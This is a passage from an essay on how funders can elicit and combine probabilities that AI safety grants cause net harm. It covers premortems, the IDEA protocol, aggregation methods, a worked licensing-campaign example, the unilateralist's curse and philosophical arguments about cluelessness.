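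It is often more useful to ask for the ratio of harm to benefit than for the absolute size of either, because the ratio can be enough for a decision even when the absolute size is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Suppose a respondent is unsure whether a grant's benefit is one in a million or a hundred in a million, but expects any harm to be three times as large as the benefit in either case. The expected effect is then positive as long as the benefit is more than three times as likely as the harm.

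The harm can also be measured in money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone costs $10 per person, or about $3.4 billion for the population of the United States, without counting future generations. Whether a $300,000 grant raises or lowers the risk by that much therefore matters far more than the cost of the grant.

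Sempere recommended working out the change in probability step by step for important decisions. His example was GovAI, the research centre that received the Oxford grant. He guessed a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it in that case. He assumed that GovAI would then raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the first three probabilities by this 5-point increase gives a 0.16% reduction in existential risk. He reported 0.081%, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%.

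Every step assumes that GovAI helps. If it instead has a 70% chance of raising the probability of a good outcome by 5 points and a 30% chance of lowering it by 10, the average gain is 0.5 points and the estimate falls to 0.016%. Unlike a ratio to a reference project, this calculation shows where a possible harm would enter. In the discussion of the career calculator, one participant suggested adding the chance that AI safety work is bad and the amount by which it would then raise the risk. The other thought it more important to have a theory of why past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating that harm.

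The questions below continue the imaginary grant from the previous section and use the same definition of risk.

> Suppose that the grant raises the risk by at least one in a million.
>
> 1. How likely is each of these increases? Your answers should add up to 100%.
>
>    - From 1 to 10 in a million: ___%
>    - From 10 to 100 in a million: ___%
>    - More than 100 in a million: ___%
>
> 2. What is the average increase? Weight each possible increase by its probability, including rare, very large ones. ___ in a million
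>
> Now suppose that the grant lowers the risk by at least one in a million, and answer the same questions about the decrease.

The bands make respondents consider large harms before they give an average, and they let the funder check that average. Answers of 90%, 8% and 2% imply an average of at least 3.7 in a million, even if every increase is at the bottom of its band. More than half of that minimum comes from the 2%. If the respondent then gives an average of 2 in a million, the funder should ask them to revise one of the answers.

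### The portfolio

A funder who has good answers for every grant still doesn't know how likely the grants are to do harm as a group. Linch, the fund manager, compared his grants to coins slightly weighted towards heads and hoped that a large number of grants would make overall harm unlikely, but he warned that grants based on the same worldview tend to fail together.

Take 100 grants of equal size, each with a 55% chance of doing one unit of good and a 45% chance of doing one unit of harm. Each has an expected effect of +0.1, so the expected total is +10 however closely the grants are connected. The spread of the total does depend on the connection. If every pair of grants has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together, the standard deviation of the total is

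√(100 × 0.99 × (1 + 99ρ)),

where 0.99 is the variance of a single grant. With independent grants this is about 10, and the normal approximation gives a 16% chance of a negative total. With a correlation of 0.2 it is about 45, and the chance is 41%.

| Correlation between grants | Number of independent grants with the same reliability | Probability that the total is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16% |
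| 0.05 | 17 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 44% |

Making more grants of the same kind doesn't solve this. With a correlation of 0.2, even a million grants are no more reliable than five independent ones.

The normal approximation can also understate the portfolio's chance of doing harm. Suppose all 100 grants depend on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. Each grant has a 77% chance of helping if the assumption is true and a 33% chance if it is false. The overall chance for each grant is still 55%, and the correlation is still about 0.2. But if the assumption is false, the total is almost certain to be negative. The portfolio therefore has about a 50% chance of doing harm, compared with 45% for a single grant. Linch's example was a set of AI safety field-building projects that might have many different routes to success and still nearly all advance capabilities more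 than alignment.

Linch also worries about a single very bad grant. If one of the 100 independent grants has an extra 5% chance of doing 50 units of harm, the chance of a negative total rises from 16% to about 20%, and the expected total falls from 10 to 7.5.

A funder who cares only about the expected effect can ignore correlation. One who wants to be reasonably confident of not having made things worse needs to ask about the portfolio directly:

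> Consider all the grants that the fund made this year. Compare the level of risk on 31 December 2036 with what it would be if the fund had left the money unspent.
>
> 1. How likely is it that the grants, taken together, raise the risk? ___%
> 2. Which assumption, if it is false, would make the largest number of these grants do harm? How likely is it to be false? ___%
> 3. How likely is a typical grant to do harm if that assumption is true, and how likely if it is false? ___% and ___%

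The funder can check the first answer against the last two. Suppose a respondent gives the portfolio a 10% chance of doing harm, but gives the main assumption a 40% chance of being false and expects 80% of the grants to do harm if it is. If the grants are similar in size, those beliefs imply at least a 40% chance that the portfolio does harm, so the respondent has probably treated the grants as independent.

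## Running the elicitation with a group of decision-makers

Most funders decide in groups, and a group can distort the answers to even a well-worded question. If a director opens the meeting by calling a grant exciting, the probabilities people then give mostly reflect how willing they are to contradict the director. Funders can avoid much of this by collecting probabilities privately before anyone discusses the grant, and by deciding only after those probabilities are final.

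### The steps in order

Most of the steps below come from the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions, and its developers later refined it in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence services' research agency began in 2011. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it.

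1. Choose the respondents. Hemming and colleagues aim for 10 to 20 people, though they report only small gains beyond 6 to 12. Age, experience, publications and colleagues' recommendations are poor guides to who will judge well. Past performance on very similar questions is the best guide, but funders hardly ever have it, so they do better to look for people who think differently from each other. For a safety grant, the group should include someone who knows the field and opposes the grant, and several people who gain nothing either way.

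2. Brief them. Everyone gets the exact terms of the grant, the wording of the question and the evidence they need to understand the proposal. Hemming and colleagues would hold back existing data and trends until after the first answers, because people anchor on the numbers they see, even irrelevant ones. That is too strict if a respondent has never read the bill or paper in question. A reasonable compromise is to send the documents but leave out reviewers' scores, the proposer's recommendation and anyone's estimate of the probability of harm.

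3. Ask for routes to harm. Each person, working alone, imagines that the grant has done harm and writes down how it happened.

4. Take private numbers. Each respondent gives the lowest plausible probability of harm, then the highest, then a best guess. People who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. Respondents may consult outsiders but not each other, and nobody has yet recommended yes or no.

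5. Share the answers and the reasons. A facilitator with no stake in the grant shows every answer under a code name. The facilitator asks what would have to happen for the highest answer to be right, then does the same for the lowest. The group is looking for misunderstandings and missing evidence and doesn't have to agree.

6. Take second numbers, again privately.

7. Combine them by a method that the fund chose beforehand, leaving out anyone who dropped out after the first round.

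8. Record dissent. The record shows every second answer next to the combined figure, with a few sentences from anyone whose answer is far from it. Only then does the group discuss whether to make the grant.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate the discussion step with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round the average of the best guesses was 10.16, although all but one of the participants had guessed 0.50 or lower. After the discussion three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. The discussion helped, but using the median of the first-round guesses would have removed most of the error without it. The starfish guesses could also be checked against a count. A fund will have no such measurement of a safety grant's net effect, so it can't assume that the person with the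 unusual answer is wrong.

For the full protocol, Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and another two to six weeks for answers to up to 30 questions. A single grant needs far fewer questions, so the procedure could probably fit into a long afternoon. Even so, most funders will want to reserve it for grants that are large, public or hard to reverse.

### Imagining failure

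For the third step, a fund can borrow the psychologist Gary Klein's premortem exercise. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly, and each team member writes down every reason they can think of. Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on the exercise thin and points out that Klein misreported the one experiment he cited. That experiment, from 1989, found that people who imagined an event had already happened produced about 30% more reasons for it, but the experimenters did not check whether the reasons were any good. Klein wrote that imagining this makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons.

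The best-known test of the premortem came later, in an experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), published in the *Proceedings Book of Abstracts* of the ISCRAM crisis-management conference. In it, 178 people evaluated a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others criticised the plan, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or did none of these. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than any other method, and according to Collins its effect was about twice that of listing pros and cons or cons alone. But once people had suggested solutions, confidence also rose most in the premortem group. A fund should therefore ask for probabilities before anyone proposes fixes, and ask again only if the fixes become part of the grant.

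People can do a premortem, in which they imagine that a plan has failed, without meeting as a group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to evaluate a university's response to a security breach. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no statistically significant difference between the effects of group and individual premortems on confidence, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

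Lower confidence makes a forecast worse if the plan was sound, so it doesn't by itself show better judgement. There is better evidence that premortems help teams find risks. Collins describes an experiment in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project. Judges found that premortem teams produced more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams also identified more of the serious risks that the original planners had missed. The advantage over asking for the worst case is less clear. *Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017) found that premortems produced more reasons for failure in an experiment with 82 people, but not in an earlier one with 72.

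In a related method, people give reasons why their own view might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. For ten others, they first wrote down all the reasons they could find for and against each answer. Writing down the reasons made their probabilities much more accurate, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers to which they gave a probability of 90% or more.

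In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Only the people who wrote just a reason against became significantly better calibrated. Those who wrote one of each often gave a reason against that merely qualified the reason in favour. Some people also found it hard to argue against their own answer, and 11 of the 66 who had to do so wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. A programme officer who has spent months on a grant may well do the same, so the facilitator should read the lists before collecting any numbers.

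Asking people to consider the opposite possibility reduces bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as they can. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports this result from two experiments with 150 participants, which covered how people assess new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality.

These results may not carry over to people judging their own projects. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers with a case heading for trial to name the minimum outcome they would count as a win and the probability of achieving it. When the cases ended, 481 of them reported what had happened. The lawyers were overconfident, and those with more years of experience were no better calibrated. Some had first listed reasons why they might fall short, but this did not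 improve their calibration. This experiment is the most relevant of these because a lawyer with a client is much more like a programme officer with a grant than a volunteer answering a general-knowledge question is. It suggests that listing routes to harm will not make a proposer's probability trustworthy.

People can also leave their own mistakes off their lists. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four studies with 2,345 people who predicted sports results, their progress towards a health goal or their score on anagrams. Premortems made them less confident but also led them to blame possible failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. A programme officer might write "the election goes the wrong way" rather than "we picked a group that insults its opponents". The fund can ask each person for at least one route to harm that begins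 with a mistake by the fund.

A respondent who already expects harm should do the reverse exercise, and first imagine that the grant has worked and explain how. A committed opponent who spends ten minutes imagining the grant's failure will probably become more certain of harm.

### A session on a licensing campaign

Suppose a fund is considering a $400,000 grant to a year-long campaign for a law that would require a licence to train the largest AI models. Five people answer the model question from earlier: the programme officer who proposed the grant, an alignment researcher, an economist, a former legislative aide, and a lawyer who has argued publicly against the campaign. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose all five assume the campaign will make a material difference. Their first answers for the probability of harm are 10%, 15%, 20%, 35% and 60%.

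The median is 20% and the mean is 28%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, so 20% becomes 0.25. Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives about 0.33, which converts back to a probability of 25%.

Suppose the five agree that the harm would be three times as large as the benefit. The break-even probability is then 25%, so the fund would make the grant if it used the median and refuse it if it used the mean. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability almost exactly at break-even. The fund could therefore reach either decision by choosing its method after seeing the answers.

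The methods also react differently to extreme answers:

| Method | First answers | If the 60% were 95% | If the 10% were 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Mean | 28% | 35% | 26% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 35% | 11% |

One person who claims near-certainty can shift the geometric mean of odds a lot, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero. An argument for the arithmetic mean is that, if the respondents agree about the sizes of the harm and the benefit, the average of their expected effects equals the expected effect at the mean probability. A fund that trusts its respondents to answer honestly should probably use the arithmetic mean, while one that suspects them of trying to steer the result is safer with the median.

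When respondents disagree about the size of the harm, the fund should work out each person's expected effect before averaging. Suppose one person sees a 10% chance of a harm of 10 units and another sees a 50% chance of a harm of 1 unit. Their expected harms are 1 and 0.5 units, which average 0.75. Averaging the probabilities and sizes separately gives 30% and 5.5 units, and multiplying those gives an expected harm of 1.65 units, more than twice as much.

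In the discussion, the facilitator asks the lawyer how the campaign would do harm. She worries that it will turn licensing into one party's cause, so that the other party blocks a better bill later. The others had expected her to say that licences would leave a few companies in control of AI, but she thinks the bill is too weak for that. The facilitator then asks all five for three more probabilities: that the campaign will make licensing a partisan issue, that it will do harm if so, and that it will do harm if not. They agree that the probability of harm is about 80% if licensing becomes partisan and 5% if it doesn't, and nearly all of their disagreement is about whether the campaign will make it partisan.

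| Respondent | First answer | Probability that licensing becomes partisan | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme officer | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| Alignment researcher | 15% | 13% | 15% |
| Economist | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Former aide | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| Lawyer | 60% | 73% | 50% |

The lawyer's first answer, for example, is 0.73 × 80% + 0.27 × 5%, or about 60%.

The former aide remembers the campaign group's last set of advertisements attacked politicians from only one party. The programme officer, who had assumed the group would work quietly, raises his answer to 15%. He explains that most of this budget would pay for drafting and meetings, and the aide and the lawyer lower their answers. The median is still 20% and the mean has moved only from 28% to 26%, so someone who saw only these averages would think the discussion had achieved almost nothing.

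But the fund now knows to investigate whether the campaign would make licensing partisan. With harm three times as large as the benefit, making the grant at a 26% probability of harm has an expected effect of 0.74 − 0.78 = −0.04 units. The expected effect is 0.95 − 0.15 = +0.80 if the campaign does not make licensing partisan, and 0.20 − 2.40 = −2.20 if it does. The second answers imply a 28% chance that licensing becomes partisan. If the fund could learn in advance whether this would happen, and made the grant only if it wouldn't, the expected effect would be 0.72 × 0.80, or about +0.58.

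A fund can't learn this for certain, but it can ask legislative staff from both parties how they saw the last campaign. It can also change the grant, for example by paying for advertisements only after the bill has sponsors from both parties, and then ask the five decision-makers about the new version. Neither step is apparent from a mean of 26% alone.

The lawyer stays at 50% and notes in the record that she expects the group to run attack advertisements whatever the contract says, because its other donors want them. A programme officer can check that with a few phone calls.

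### Proposers and senior staff

The programme officer has incentives to give a low probability of net harm. He found the campaign group, spent weeks on the application and will look better if the fund approves it. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts were more often overconfident when they had some commitment to the outcome. His estimate could therefore be too low even if he is sincere. Nobody will observe the grant's net effect, so he also has little reason to fear being proved wrong.

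One remedy is to show the proposer's answer to the group but leave it out of the combined figure. Among the first answers, this raises the median from 20% to 27.5% and the mean from 28% to 32.5%. The median is then above the break-even probability of 25%, so a fund that relied on it would refuse. But the lawyer has argued against the campaign in public and also has a position to defend. Leaving out both answers returns the median to 20% and lowers the mean to 23%. The fund should therefore set a rule for who counts as having a stake before it sees the answers.

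Junior staff may change their honest answers to match the director's. Code names help, though in an office of five people everyone can probably guess who wrote what. It is safer for someone from outside the fund to collect the answers and for the director to speak last. Similarly, when a fund scores applications, the scores are independent only if the other managers cannot see the lead reviewer's. Hemming and colleagues report that experience is a poor guide to accuracy, so a fund that defers to its director also loses little by stopping.

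### What SHELF and Cooke's model would change

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, keeps the private first answers and the discussion but replaces the second private answers with a joint one. In *SHELF*, Gosling (2018) describes a group that shares information under a facilitator's guidance and reaches a consensus. The members try to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would think, though their own beliefs may still differ. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) covers this concept in a lecture on groups of experts.

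In the licensing session, the programme officer could accept that such an observer would say 25% without conceding the argument. The fund's board would also get one clear answer, but it would not see the lawyer's 50% unless someone recorded it separately. The five would also have to settle on the figure face to face, where rank and persistence count most. SHELF seems better suited to uncertain quantities, for which the group agrees on a whole distribution. A fund could use it to estimate how many votes the next bill would lose because of a partisan fight, and still collect the probability of harm privately. SHELF's developers, Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, write on its website that an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should be able to run a competent session.

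Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, which are questions from their own field whose true answers are known or will become known (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019). Colson and Cooke (2017) explain the scoring in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Experts give ranges for each quantity, and the model calculates how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to do as badly as they did. For example, if seven of an expert's ten 90% ranges miss the truth, the chance of a well-calibrated expert doing that badly is about one in 110,000. The model multiplies this measure of accuracy by a measure of how informative the ranges are, and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off.

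Such weights can change the result a lot. If only the aide and the lawyer passed the test, with weights of 70% and 30%, the first answers would combine to about 43% instead of 28%.

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies, each with 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weights scored better in 32 studies when the same questions were used to set the weights and judge the result. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions and judged them on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26 studies on a score that multiplies accuracy by informativeness. The advantage came from informativeness, since the performance-weighted answers were only about 75% as accurate as the equally weighted ones. A funder asking for a single probability mainly wants accuracy, so even this result is a weak argument for performance weights here.

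The larger obstacle is the lack of test questions. Asking whether past safety grants did net harm would require a list of grants with known net effects, and people still disagree about whether even RLHF has done net good or harm. The fund could ask about observable outcomes instead, such as whether a bill left committee or how many laboratories adopted a test. But someone who predicts committee votes well may still be bad at judging whether a law makes the world safer. Koriat and colleagues describe a training programme that improved people's calibration on one kind of question but not on questions with different content, even when the answer format was the same.

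*Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* compares the existing guidelines and concludes that almost none of the choices between methods have empirical support. It favours individual answers for national decisions about health technologies, but accepts that some settings may need group discussion. For a fund's judgements of harm, IDEA seems the best starting point, because it needs no test questions and preserves disagreement.

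### When any one funder can act

A careful refusal may not stop a harmful campaign, because the campaigners can apply elsewhere and need only one funder. Suppose the five respondents ran separate funds and agreed that the harm would be six times the benefit, which puts the break-even probability of harm at about 14%. Four would refuse, but the programme officer would fund the campaign regardless of the lawyer's 60% estimate.

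When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the person most optimistic about it decides whether it happens. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when everyone is well-meaning and careful, because honest mistakes are enough to cause it.

In a simple example, a campaign has a true expected effect of −1 unit. Each funder estimates the effect with an independent error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is willing to fund it if their estimate is above zero.

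| Who decides | Chance that the harmful campaign gets the money |
|---|---|
| One funder | 16% |
| Any one of five funders | 58% |
| Any one of ten funders | 82% |
| A majority of five funders | 3% |

Real funders often read the same reports and talk to the same people, so their errors overlap and the risk with five funders is somewhere between 16% and 58%. Giving every funder a veto makes a beneficial campaign less likely to be funded. If the campaign's true effect were +1, it would get the money only 42% of the time, because the most pessimistic of the five would decide.

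Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should be more reluctant to act than their own judgement suggests, and should give weight to what the others think. A fund can start by asking applicants who else has turned them down. A refusal alone is weak evidence of harm, since the other funder may have run out of money. Asking that funder for a probability of harm, and how that harm would most likely happen, is more useful. If four careful groups independently expected harm, the fifth should check whether it has information the others lacked.

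This matters more when others can't undo the damage. Other researchers can correct a confusing paper that one fund paid for, but if a fund pays for advertisements that turn a party against licensing, every other group working on AI legislation then has to face that party's opposition.

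## What to record when the respondent cannot tell the sign

The second item of the model question asks whether a grant lowers or raises the risk on average, and lets respondents write that they cannot tell. A respondent may write this because they haven't read the proposal, because they have studied it for weeks and find the arguments evenly balanced, or because they think nobody could justify an answer, which is the cluelessness mentioned in the first section. Recording "50%" for all three hides differences that should change what the fund does next.

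### Effects that cancel and reasons that don't

The problem began as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and cluelessness* (2000) starts from the fact that many actions change which people will exist. The consequences of such an action include everything those people and their descendants do, so its foreseeable effects are a tiny part of the total. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out the resulting argument. If only actual consequences matter, nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But everybody can tell that he did, so consequentialism is false.

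A funder faces the practical side of this problem whatever they think about consequentialism. A grant for testing language models might lead three researchers to move to a new city, where they meet different people and have different children. One of those children could affect the world more than the tests do.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts that such effects will not actually cancel out. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children they conceive. But Greaves argues that the effects cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. The two stories get the same probability, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness,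 and it gives a respondent no reason to leave the question blank. A forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, also concludes that invisible high stakes do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

Lenman rejects this kind of reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, the principle gives a red book a probability of 50% when the options are "red" and "not red", but 10% when the options are ten different colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since people rely on one whenever they toss a coin or interpret a medical trial, and that the old lady example is a clear case for it.

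The book example is still a useful warning for elicitation. A respondent who thinks of one way a grant could help and three ways it could backfire might weight all four equally and answer 75%. If they had described the three as a single danger, they would have answered 50%, though neither answer would reflect any evidence about the grant.

Greaves thinks cases of complex cluelessness are harder. Someone faces complex cluelessness about two actions when they have some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of one would tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments concern different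 things, such as innovation and pressure on the environment, so they are not symmetrical like the stories about the dictator. According to Greaves, no plausible principle requires a person to say 50% whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

The licensing law from earlier sections fits her description. A respondent can know the arguments about loss of control and concentration of power well and still have no method for weighing them against each other.

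Greaves points out that people often have reasons on both sides of a decision and no formula for weighing them, for example when choosing a job or deciding whether to give up caffeine. Most of them decide without much distress. So conflicting reasons can't be enough to justify "cannot tell", or respondents could write it about every grant.

### Ranges of probability

Some respondents will say that the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single figure within it. Philosophers call such a belief an imprecise probability and represent it as a set of probability functions, each with its own expected value for the intervention.

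Suppose a grant would do either one unit of good or one unit of harm, and the respondent puts the probability of harm *p* anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. The expected effect is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. It is +0.4 at one end of the range and −0.2 at the other, so its sign is undetermined. A range of 0.1 to 0.4 is just as wide, but the expected effect runs from +0.8 to +0.2 and is positive throughout. The sign is undetermined only when the range includes the break-even probability, which depends on the size of the harm.

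| Probability of harm | Expected effect if the harm equals the benefit | Expected effect if the harm is three times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | +0.9 to +0.6 | +0.8 to +0.2 |
| 10% to 40% | +0.8 to +0.2 | +0.6 to −0.6 |
| 30% to 60% | +0.4 to −0.2 | −0.2 to −1.4 |

A respondent who puts the probability of net harm between 30% and 60% can't tell the sign of the expected effect if the possible harm and benefit are equally large, but can if the harm is three times as large as the benefit.

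This kind of range has no best guess within it, unlike the range between the lowest and highest plausible values collected in the IDEA protocol, so the record has to show whether the respondent had a best guess.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) defends the maximality rule for someone with such a range. Under this rule, one action is preferable to another only if every probability function in the set gives it the higher expected value. He compares the bed-net charity with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a memorable experience. Tiny changes in human extinction risk would outweigh the direct effects of either donation, and nobody knows which way those changes go. The rule therefore permits a person who cares only about doing the most good to give to either charity.

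Mogensen expects much the same for work on the long-term future, including work on AI risk, because there is no good evidence that it achieves its ultimate aims and none is forthcoming. He admits that he can't prove a rational person's range has to be so wide, and he relies on intuition for that step. He is also inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

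### Mechanisms nobody has thought of

The range in the example covered uncertainty about known arguments. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the larger difficulty is unawareness, meaning that many of an action's important consequences have never occurred to anyone. One missing consideration can reverse a judgement. For example, someone who had never heard that advanced AI might be hard to control could sensibly favour building it as fast as possible to help with every other danger.

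DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people shouldn't use ordinary expected value when they can't conceive of many of the relevant futures. He also doubts that anyone's intuition accounts for the missing factors precisely enough. A respondent could add an allowance for them, but the sign of the total may depend on which allowance they choose, and they have no basis for treating any one as correct. He concludes that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, should suspend judgment.

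Unknown mechanisms cancel in expectation, like the stories about the dictator, only if the respondent has no hint of their direction. Usually the respondent has several hints that conflict. For instance, a person who learns that one kind of safety research sped up AI capabilities has some reason to suspect that other safety work has done the same without anyone noticing.

DiGiovanni's argument applies to actions in general, though, so a fund can't use it to reject a particular grant. Refusing the grant would also have consequences nobody has thought of.

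Jesse Clifton acted on arguments like these when he left the leadership of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on an enormous scale. In his statement on leaving, Clifton (2025) wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that people are clueless about whether work against s-risks reduces expected total suffering. The three other researchers on the centre's conceptual team, including DiGiovanni, had come to a similar view. The rest of the staff and the board had not, and still favoured the centre's existing priorities. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, who took over, wrote that they took the arguments seriously but remained convinced that the work should continue.

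The four researchers who agreed had worked closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent conclusions. The board members had chosen to oversee an organisation with this mission, which may have affected their judgement too. Clifton moved part of his time to animal welfare grantmaking at another funder, Polaris Ventures, and said he could not confidently rule out that cluelessness undermined that work as well.

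If asked for the probability that the centre was doing harm, Clifton and a sceptical board member might have said 50% and 45%. Those figures look like near-agreement, so a reader would have missed a disagreement serious enough for an executive director to step down.

### The case for a best guess

Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, thinks respondents should give a single figure and say how unsure they are of it. He sees no false precision in this as long as they state that uncertainty. He also thinks people nearly always find some parts of their range more plausible than others. Someone might say the chance of rain could be 5% or 70%, but still have an impression of which is more reasonable.

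A respondent who has such impressions can use them as weights to average the figures. Suppose the person with the range of 30% to 60% gives 30% a weight of 0.5, 45% a weight of 0.3 and 60% a weight of 0.2. The average is 40.5%, and the expected effect is +0.19. The sign was undetermined only because the range left out which figures the person found more plausible.

Lewis also objects that the most extreme member of a set of probability functions can block every comparison. If a grant is better under 99 functions but not under one other, the maximality rule gives no preference. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, another forum post, adds that no sharp line separates reasonable from unreasonable probabilities, so it is often arbitrary whether a set includes its most extreme members. If the respondent had set the upper limit at 49% instead of 60%, the sign would have been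 positive.

Evidence can also fail to narrow a range. Suppose a respondent starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the probability that a coin of unknown bias lands heads. The range represents a set of starting opinions. However many times the coin lands heads, some opinion in the set still supports almost any answer, so the range stays at 0 to 1. Lewis fears that ranges about long-run effects would fail to narrow in the same way.

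The wider the range, the more serious this problem is. Suppose a study produces a result that is three times as likely if the grant is beneficial as if it is harmful. The result moves a range of 30% to 60% for the probability of harm down to about 13% to 33%, which settles the sign if the possible harm and benefit are equal in size. A range of 1% to 99% would need five independent results of that strength before its upper end fell below 50%. Respondents who give very wide ranges should know that this implies almost no evidence would change the fund's decision.

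Lewis uses forecasting as evidence that best guesses are worth having. In December 2017 he gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019, though he knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries involved. None of them scheduled one. Across many such topics, both he and the median forecaster on the same questions did substantially better than chance.

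Those questions resolved within a year or so, and many had a usable base rate. Lewis concedes that no question about very long-run trends has ever resolved, but replies that ordinary forecasting also involves leaps, such as judging from a rumour how likely an official is to keep his job. His reply seems right for questions like whether a campaign will make licensing partisan. It is weaker support for a guess about a grant's total effect, because the forecaster never finds out which leaps were mistakes.

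The argument from unawareness may also prove too much. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* accepts imprecise probabilities but finds it strange that cluelessness could go so deep that a person has no better reason to learn about their options than to do something at random. If learning can make someone less clueless, some actions seem justified after all. DiGiovanni answers that reflection changes which strategies come to mind later, and may lead a person to try something worse than they otherwise would have. The paper replies that examples of learning going wrong don't show that learning in general is unjustified, and asks why altruism should differ here from any other goal.

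The author admits that imprecise probabilities make learning less straightforward. New information can widen a range, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, so a respondent gives heads a probability of 50%. A reliable witness then reports that the coin landed heads if the licensing bill is harmful and tails if it is not. The probability of heads must now equal the probability that the bill is harmful, which the respondent puts at 30% to 60%, so it widens from 50% to that range. This is odd, but it's a poor reason for a fund to avoid research. In the same thread, a reader who works on animal welfare wrote that they would have been significantly more likely to work on AI safety without DiGiovanni's sequence, so these arguments can change what people do.

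In 2025 Sylvester Kollin, Clifton and co-authors proposed a compromise called bracketing. Roughly, a person who is clueless about an action's effects on some individuals sets those effects aside and decides based on the effects on the others. With chatbots that react badly to any mention of suicide, for example, a respondent might be clueless about how a stricter refusal policy affects the long-run future, but confident that it harms patients now. With the long-run effects set aside, the policy looks harmful.

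Bracketing, or setting aside the effects that respondents are clueless about, helps less with most safety grants because those effects are the reason for making the grant. Without them, the main remaining effect of funding a paper on detecting deception in models is employment for its authors. The result also depends on which effects the respondent sets aside, so the record needs to list them.

The model question covers only the change in one defined risk, so a respondent who is clueless about a grant's total effect may still be able to answer it. The fund should ask for that answer before accepting "cannot tell".

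### Separating "50% after study" from "no idea"

Linch warned that his own figures weren't resilient. Lewis recommends reporting every probability together with its resilience, and calls a probability fragile if more thought or evidence would probably move it a lot. To gauge resilience, a fund can ask respondents, "If you spent another month on this question, what would your answer be?"

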